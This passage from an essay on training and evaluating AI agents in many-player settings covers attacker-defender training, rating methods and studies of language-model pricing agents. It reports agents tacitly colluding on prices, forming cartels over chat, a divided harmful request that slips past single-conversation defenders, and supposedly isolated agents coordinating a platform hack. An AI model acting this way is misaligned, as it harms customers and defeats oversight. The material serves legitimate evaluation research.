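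Even that would not be enough if the defender saw only one conversation at a time, because it could not tell a piece of the harmful plan from the same request by an innocent user. If the attacker supplied every request, the defender's safest strategy would be to refuse them all, so the guarantee would be valid but useless, like the guaranteed score in Hanabi with a hostile partner.

The developer could mix in innocent requests at a realistic rate, but the result would then depend on an estimate of that rate and would no longer be a worst-case guarantee. Alternatively, the developer could let the defender see related conversations, which makes the problem solvable in principle but requires changing the deployed system as well as the attacker.

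### Training for many-agent settings

The simplest proposal is to train with varied partners or opponents. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They trained another attacker against nine fixed defenders, and its attacks on one defender often failed on the others, so it had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Attackers trained against improving defenders also did better against unfamiliar defenders than attackers trained alone.

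Preference training provides similar evidence. Cai and Zheng discuss a many-player game by Wu and colleagues, in which each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. Because this payoff is an average of two-player payoffs, the solution of the two-player game is still an equilibrium, and the extra players add no new guarantee. Training against varied opponents nevertheless gave better results than Nash learning. In both cases, variety made models better against a range of single opponents, but neither experiment tested several opponents acting together.

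A second proposal changes what the agent tries to achieve. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train small language models to maximize

u − λₑ × e − λ꜀ × c − λₓ × x.

Here u is the agent's payoff, e is how much a set of adversarial opponents gains from the agent, c is how often the agent joins in harmful coordination, and x is the cost to others. Each λ sets the size of one of the three penalties. Among these methods, this is the most direct attempt to account for what a two-player contest leaves out.

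The results are mixed. In Kuhn poker, both models reached a point where the test opponents gained nothing from them, but these opponents followed fixed strategies and had not trained to beat the models. One model was also easier to exploit at the end of training (0.847) than at the start (0.705). In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same model became much harder to exploit, as the opponents' gain fell from 5.0 to 1.25, but its measured harm to others rose from 0.15 to 0.26. The best overall result came from a negotiation game, where harm to others was measured by how often talks broke down, which mainly hurts the negotiators.

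It is also unclear how much the penalties affected training. The method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces the better ones, so a penalty shared by all of them cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem and say they avoid it by calculating exploitability separately for each attempt, but their published algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from every attempt. All five games have two players, and the researchers acknowledge that larger games would need a way to measure collusion by coalitions.

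A third proposal is to change the rules agents interact under instead of changing the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, accusing saves a suspect at most two years. An enforced penalty of more than two years for any accusation would therefore make silence the best choice whatever the other suspect did. The agents would not need to share a convention or care about each other, but someone would have to detect accusations and impose the penalty.

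The evidence for such rules comes mostly from theory and from games designed around them. The Diplomacy protocol for binding contracts and the checkable pledges in Cogplomacy show that developers can build such rules, but commercial agents would need an enforcer that all their developers accept. A rule requiring services to share records of related requests could also help with the divided request, because the defender could then see the pieces together. Sharing these records would somewhat reduce the privacy of the innocent users who send most of the requests.

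## Evaluating agents that will meet many others

The defender that unknowingly completed three pieces of a harmful plan would pass any test that grades one response at a time. Developers have to test an agent in a group to find out how it behaves in one, and their choice of the other participants can reverse the result.

### One agent, three scores

In the majority vote game, a player in the minority loses 1 and each player in the majority gains 1/2. An agent that always chooses 0 and an agent that always chooses 1 are equally good, because swapping the names of the actions turns one into the other.

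| Players | Payoff of each 0-agent | Payoff of each 1-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three 0-agents | 0 | – |
| Two 0-agents, one 1-agent | 1/2 | −1 |
| One 0-agent, two 1-agents | −1 | 1/2 |

When a developer tests the 0-agent, one copy gets the worst possible score against two copies of its rival, and two copies get the best possible score against one. In self-play, the agent scores 0. All three scores are correct, but none measures the agent's general skill.

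A series of two-player matches avoids this problem only by leaving out the part of the game that matters. With two players there is no majority to join, and in poker or bargaining there is no third player to team up against or be pressured by.

Evaluators also cannot test every combination of agents. If copies are allowed, ten agents can fill the seven seats of a Diplomacy game in 11,440 combinations, even ignoring who plays which power. Testing each agent alone against six copies of every other agent covers 90 of them.

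### What each test can show

| Test | Who fills the other seats | What the score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | How well the agent does among players with its own habits | How it does with anyone else |
| Cross-play between seeds | Agents from other runs of the same code | Whether chance events in training change the agent's conventions | Whether other methods lead to the same conventions |
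| Cross-play between developers | Agents that others built | How well it does with the agents that exist now | Later versions and untested combinations |
| One against many | Copies of one other agent | How it does as a newcomer in an established group | What happens once it is common |
| Many against one | Copies of the agent and one outsider | How an outsider does once the agent is common | How the agent does alone |
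| Trained exploiter | An opponent trained to beat the frozen agent, plus fixed players | A loss that is certainly possible | Whether a better exploiter could do more damage |
| Trained coalition | Opponents trained together against the frozen agent | How much damage a coordinated group can do | Whether such a group would form |

One-against-many and many-against-one tests measure different things, so a developer needs both. For example, DORA and the human-trained SearchBot each scored below an equal share when playing alone among six copies of the other. A company that releases a single agent into an existing market should care most about the first test. If it expects thousands of customers to use the same agent, the second test also matters because it shows how the agent treats outsiders.

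An exploiter test has to specify the exploiter's objective. In a two-player constant-sum game, maximizing the exploiter's payoff is the same as minimizing the tested agent's. With more players, an exploiter that maximizes its own payoff may gain at the expense of other players, so its success doesn't show how much the tested agent would lose.

The test must also let opponents use different strategies. In the majority vote game with reversed payoffs, any player loses 1/2 against two opponents who always choose different numbers. But if both opponents must use the same strategy, choosing 0 independently with probability p, an agent that flips a coin earns 1/2 − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is never below 0. Ge and colleagues trained exploiters that all shared one strategy. That was enough to find the true minimum in the ordinary majority vote game, but here it would put the coin-flipping agent's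 minimum at 0 when it is actually −1/2.

Even with the same players in the same seats, a model's score can depend on its instructions and on whether players can exchange messages. Duffy and colleagues compared the language models o3 and Kimi K2 in Diplomacy, each playing against six copies of a small model. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi K2 on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory (p = 0.021). With messages, the gap was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. In a separate experiment, prompts urging attack raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three in ten games to nine.

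### Why ratings break down

Evaluators often condense many results into one rating per agent. The best known is Elo, which chess uses. It predicts that a player with rating r₁ will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

against a player with rating r₂, so a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%. This works if the better player usually wins, but no set of ratings can express that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock.

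Duplicate entrants can also distort ratings based on average results. Suppose a tournament has one agent that plays rock, one that plays paper and ten that play scissors. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, rock averages 0.75 over the whole field, scissors 0 and paper −0.75. With only one scissors agent, all three would average 0.

Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, solves both problems for two-player zero-sum games. It uses a game in which two players each choose an agent to enter, and rates each agent by its expected payoff against the equilibrium mixture of that game. In the example, the ten scissors agents share one third of the probability, and every agent gets a rating of 0.

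With more players or mixed interests, Elo can't predict the result, because the result no longer depends on just two ratings. Nash averaging has an equilibrium selection problem, because an agent's rating can depend on which equilibrium the evaluator selects. In the coordination game, the agent that plays *a* is worth 1 at one equilibrium and 0 at the other.

### Ratings for many players

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, replace the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute and allows players to coordinate. If σ is the equilibrium and G the payoff, an agent's payoff rating is

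r(a) = the sum of G(a, b) × σ(b | a) over every combination b of the other players' agents.

Agent a's rating is the average payoff of a player who enters it, given what the other players do when that player enters it. Many coarse correlated equilibria usually exist, so the method picks one that is as stable as possible and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as it can. In the coordination game, it picks an even mix of "both a" and "both b", and both agents get a rating of 1.

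Marris and colleagues also applied the method to football results from the 2018/19 Premier League season, which they modelled as a game between a home club, an away club and a player who picks the location. Leicester and Crystal Palace finished mid-table but got top ratings as away clubs, because they did well against the opponents that matter in the equilibrium.

These payoff ratings can still change when someone enters a duplicate. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, fix this by rating an agent by how much a player would gain, on average, by switching to it from the equilibrium:

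r(a) = the sum of σ(x) × [G(a, x₋) − G(x)] over all combinations x,

where x₋ is what the other players enter in combination x. No rating is above 0, and higher is better. The calculation works as follows:

1. Find the joint distribution for which the largest gain from switching to any one agent is as small as possible.
2. Give the agents that reach this limit that gain as their rating, and fix it.
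3. Repeat with the remaining agents until all of them have ratings.

In the majority vote game, the first step finds an even mix of "everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1". A player who switched to always choosing 0 would lose 1 point half the time, so the 0-agent's rating is −1/2, and so is the 1-agent's. Adding nine more copies of the 0-agent changes neither rating. If the evaluator instead averaged over opponents drawn at random from the eleven agents, the 0-agent would score 0.07 and the 1-agent −0.74.

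The deviation rating is fairer when the list of entrants is arbitrary. But if ten of every eleven deployed agents choose 0, the simple average is the better forecast. The 1-agent would do badly, and a rating that ignores how common each agent is would not show this.

To rate language models, Marris and colleagues built a three-player game from the benchmark LiveBench. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses one of 18 tasks. Each model player's payoff is its model's lead over the other on that task. The task player's payoff is the size of the gap, so it is rewarded for choosing tasks that separate the models. Elo produced almost the same ranking as a simple average. Deviation ratings put four models from 2024 in a tie for first, because each was strongest at something different.

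Deviation ratings may also help developers select agents. In a simulation, Marris and colleagues repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a small population with new random strategies. Using deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium in both a zero-sum game and a general-sum game, while using average scores did so only in the zero-sum game.

Neither method gives a guaranteed minimum payoff, because both describe an agent's performance only when the others follow a particular equilibrium. Both also need a table of payoffs for every combination of agents. The linear programs are fast relative to the size of that table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of seats.

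### Opponents from a large pool

Random matching can make evaluation much simpler. Suppose a platform has N players with fixed strategies and draws an agent's n − 1 opponents from them at random. The pool's average strategy is to pick one of the N players at random and act as that player would. Ge and colleagues prove that replacing each real opponent with the average strategy changes the agent's expected payoff by at most

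2(n − 2)²/N,

when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The proof compares two ways of filling the table:

1. On the real platform, no player can sit in two seats at once. If each seat independently uses the average strategy, two seats may copy the same player.
2. This is the only difference. When no player appears twice, every combination of opponents is equally likely under both methods.
3. The chance that someone appears twice is 1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − (n − 2)/N), which is at most (n − 2)²/N.
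4. Payoffs can differ by at most 2, which gives the bound.

With six players and a pool of 1,000, the bound is 2 × 16/1,000 = 0.032. The exact probability in step 3 is about 1%, so the real difference is at most 0.02. With a pool of only 50, the formula gives 0.64, which is too loose to be useful.

So an evaluator can test the agent against the average strategy instead of against every combination of opponents. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent that copies the average strategy also comes within 0.032 of an equal share. Random seating limits collusion too, because if two of the 1,000 players are working together, both will be among the agent's five opponents only about once in 50,000 games.

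The result fails if the opponents' choices are linked. Suppose all 1,000 players in a majority vote pool are copies of one model, and each update makes them all choose 0 or all choose 1, with equal probability. Over many updates the average strategy is 50/50, and an agent that always chooses 0 would break even against two independent 50/50 opponents. But the two copies it meets always make the same choice, so it loses 1/2 per game on average. Under the formula, which assumes that players choose independently, the difference would be at most 0.002.

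The bound can fail when a common cause, such as an update, a shared random seed or the same piece of news, changes the behaviour of many copies at once. It still holds for copies with identical strategies if each keeps its strategy fixed and randomizes separately. An evaluator should therefore count independent sources of behaviour rather than accounts. Suppose 1,000 agents run on four models, and the copies of each model change behaviour together. At least two of an agent's five opponents must then share a model, and putting N = 4 into the formula gives a bound of 8, which is uninformative because payoffs can differ by at most 2.

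Agents that adapt together cause the same problem even if they began with different strategies. Ge and colleagues argue that a large population won't quickly adapt to one player. That is plausible for people at a casino, but less so when a few companies can update most of the population overnight. The argument also depends on the agent being a small part of the population, so it doesn't cover a popular agent whose release changes how everyone else plays.

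### Pricing agents

The most detailed evidence on groups of language-model agents comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents set prices for competing sellers. With two sellers, the agents soon charged more than the competitive price, without communicating or being told to coordinate. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more they charged.

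Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number and type of sellers, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents, told to maximize long-run profit, charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. A test with two sellers would not have predicted this rise and fall. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the increase to 10%, and giving one agent less market data cut it to 7%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one only cut it to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

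Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Each agent saw the last 20 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, but could not send messages. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each, and measured the last 50 periods. On the index below, 0 is the profit sellers earn at the competitive equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly profit. The middle column shows what an evaluator would predict by averaging the results from single-model markets.

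| Sellers | Predicted index | Actual index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | – | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | – | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | – | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | – | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
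| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by up to 0.38, but results varied so much between runs that none of the seven gaps is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence on stability is much stronger. Prices settled in 50 of 60 two-model runs without GPT and in only 6 of 60 with it.

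The index can also mislead when used alone. The GPT markets scored below 0 because their average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, drove customers away. A market's score doesn't show which agents gain, either. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly.

Copies of a model also acted alike without communicating. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing this as stable cooperation.

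Lee did not train an exploiter, but the data suggest that one could do well. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. If one seller drops from the monopoly price to 1.50 and its three rivals keep their prices unchanged, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may respond differently.

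The same model can also behave differently depending on how it is connected to a market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two such setups in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and set a new price every period could keep prices high against their own copies. Agents that saw only a summary and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers mixed different setups, some agents set a high price as an anchor and then regularly undercut it, which could keep both sellers' prices above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a company deploys an agent as well as its model and prompt.

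### Conventions and marketplaces

Groups of language models can also develop shared habits that none of them shows alone. In the usual experiment, agents meet in pairs, try to choose the same name for something, and remember earlier meetings. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues, in which populations of such agents settled on shared names without central direction. A committed minority that always used a different name could then overturn the convention.

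Critics suggested that the models were only repeating what they had read about this experiment. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a memorized script would not explain why committed minorities succeed. Some groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents also switched from one name to another without a committed minority. This is good evidence against a fixed script, though the models may still have learned from text how groups of people form conventions.

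More importantly for evaluation, populations developed a preference for one name even when tests of individual agents found none. The strength and direction of this preference differed between models. But these experiments may not represent mixed populations. For instance, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studies only groups built from a single model, and it uses word pairs chosen because they were already known to produce bias.

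In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. A test of whether a shopping agent can recognize the best of several offers might miss this, because the harm depends on sellers competing to answer first. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites related work in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, each learned to exploit shopping agents' biases in ways that reinforced each other and harmed customers.

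### Are board games a poor model?

Much of the evidence on many-player training comes from games whose players cannot leave, sue or switch each other off. Deployed agents can talk and sign contracts, and their operators can identify them and shut them down. A critic could reasonably argue that these differences remove most of the problem.

Talking helps agents that want the same thing, so the huge losses between separately trained Hanabi agents poorly predict how agents that share English will do. But talking also makes coalitions easier to form. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about a simulated auction, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although they were told only to maximize profit. Developers also may not control which agents can talk to each other. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents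 found a way to communicate and coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

Enforced contracts can do more than messages, but they bind only those who sign them, and two parties can sign one that harms a third. The pricing agents show that sellers can keep prices high without any agreement that a court could annul.

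Identifying agents lets them build reputations and lets a platform exclude cheats. For evaluation, though, it is more useful to know which model an agent runs on than which company uses it, because forty separately owned shops may all run the same model and respond to an update on the same day.

An operator who can shut an agent down can limit the losses they see. If the agent loses a little on each deal, the operator can stop it after a hundred deals, however exploitable it is. This makes a guaranteed minimum less important than it is in a poker match, at least where single mistakes do little damage. Shutdown doesn't help when the damage is quick and irreversible. It also works badly when the operator profits and others bear the losses. For example, a shop has no reason to switch off a pricing agent that earns close to monopoly profits.

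Scores from board games do not carry over to deployed agents. DORA's results don't measure how often a company's purchasing agent will misread a supplier, and Pluribus's success is little evidence of how agents will behave in markets where collusion is profitable and unpoliced. The counterexamples are still relevant, because a theorem that guaranteed safety in every many-agent setting would also have to hold in the majority vote game. Letting the players talk doesn't remove the problem, since any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if everybody ignores the messages. Enforceable rules can remove it, but then the safety comes from the rules and their enforcement, so an evaluator has to test those together with the agents.
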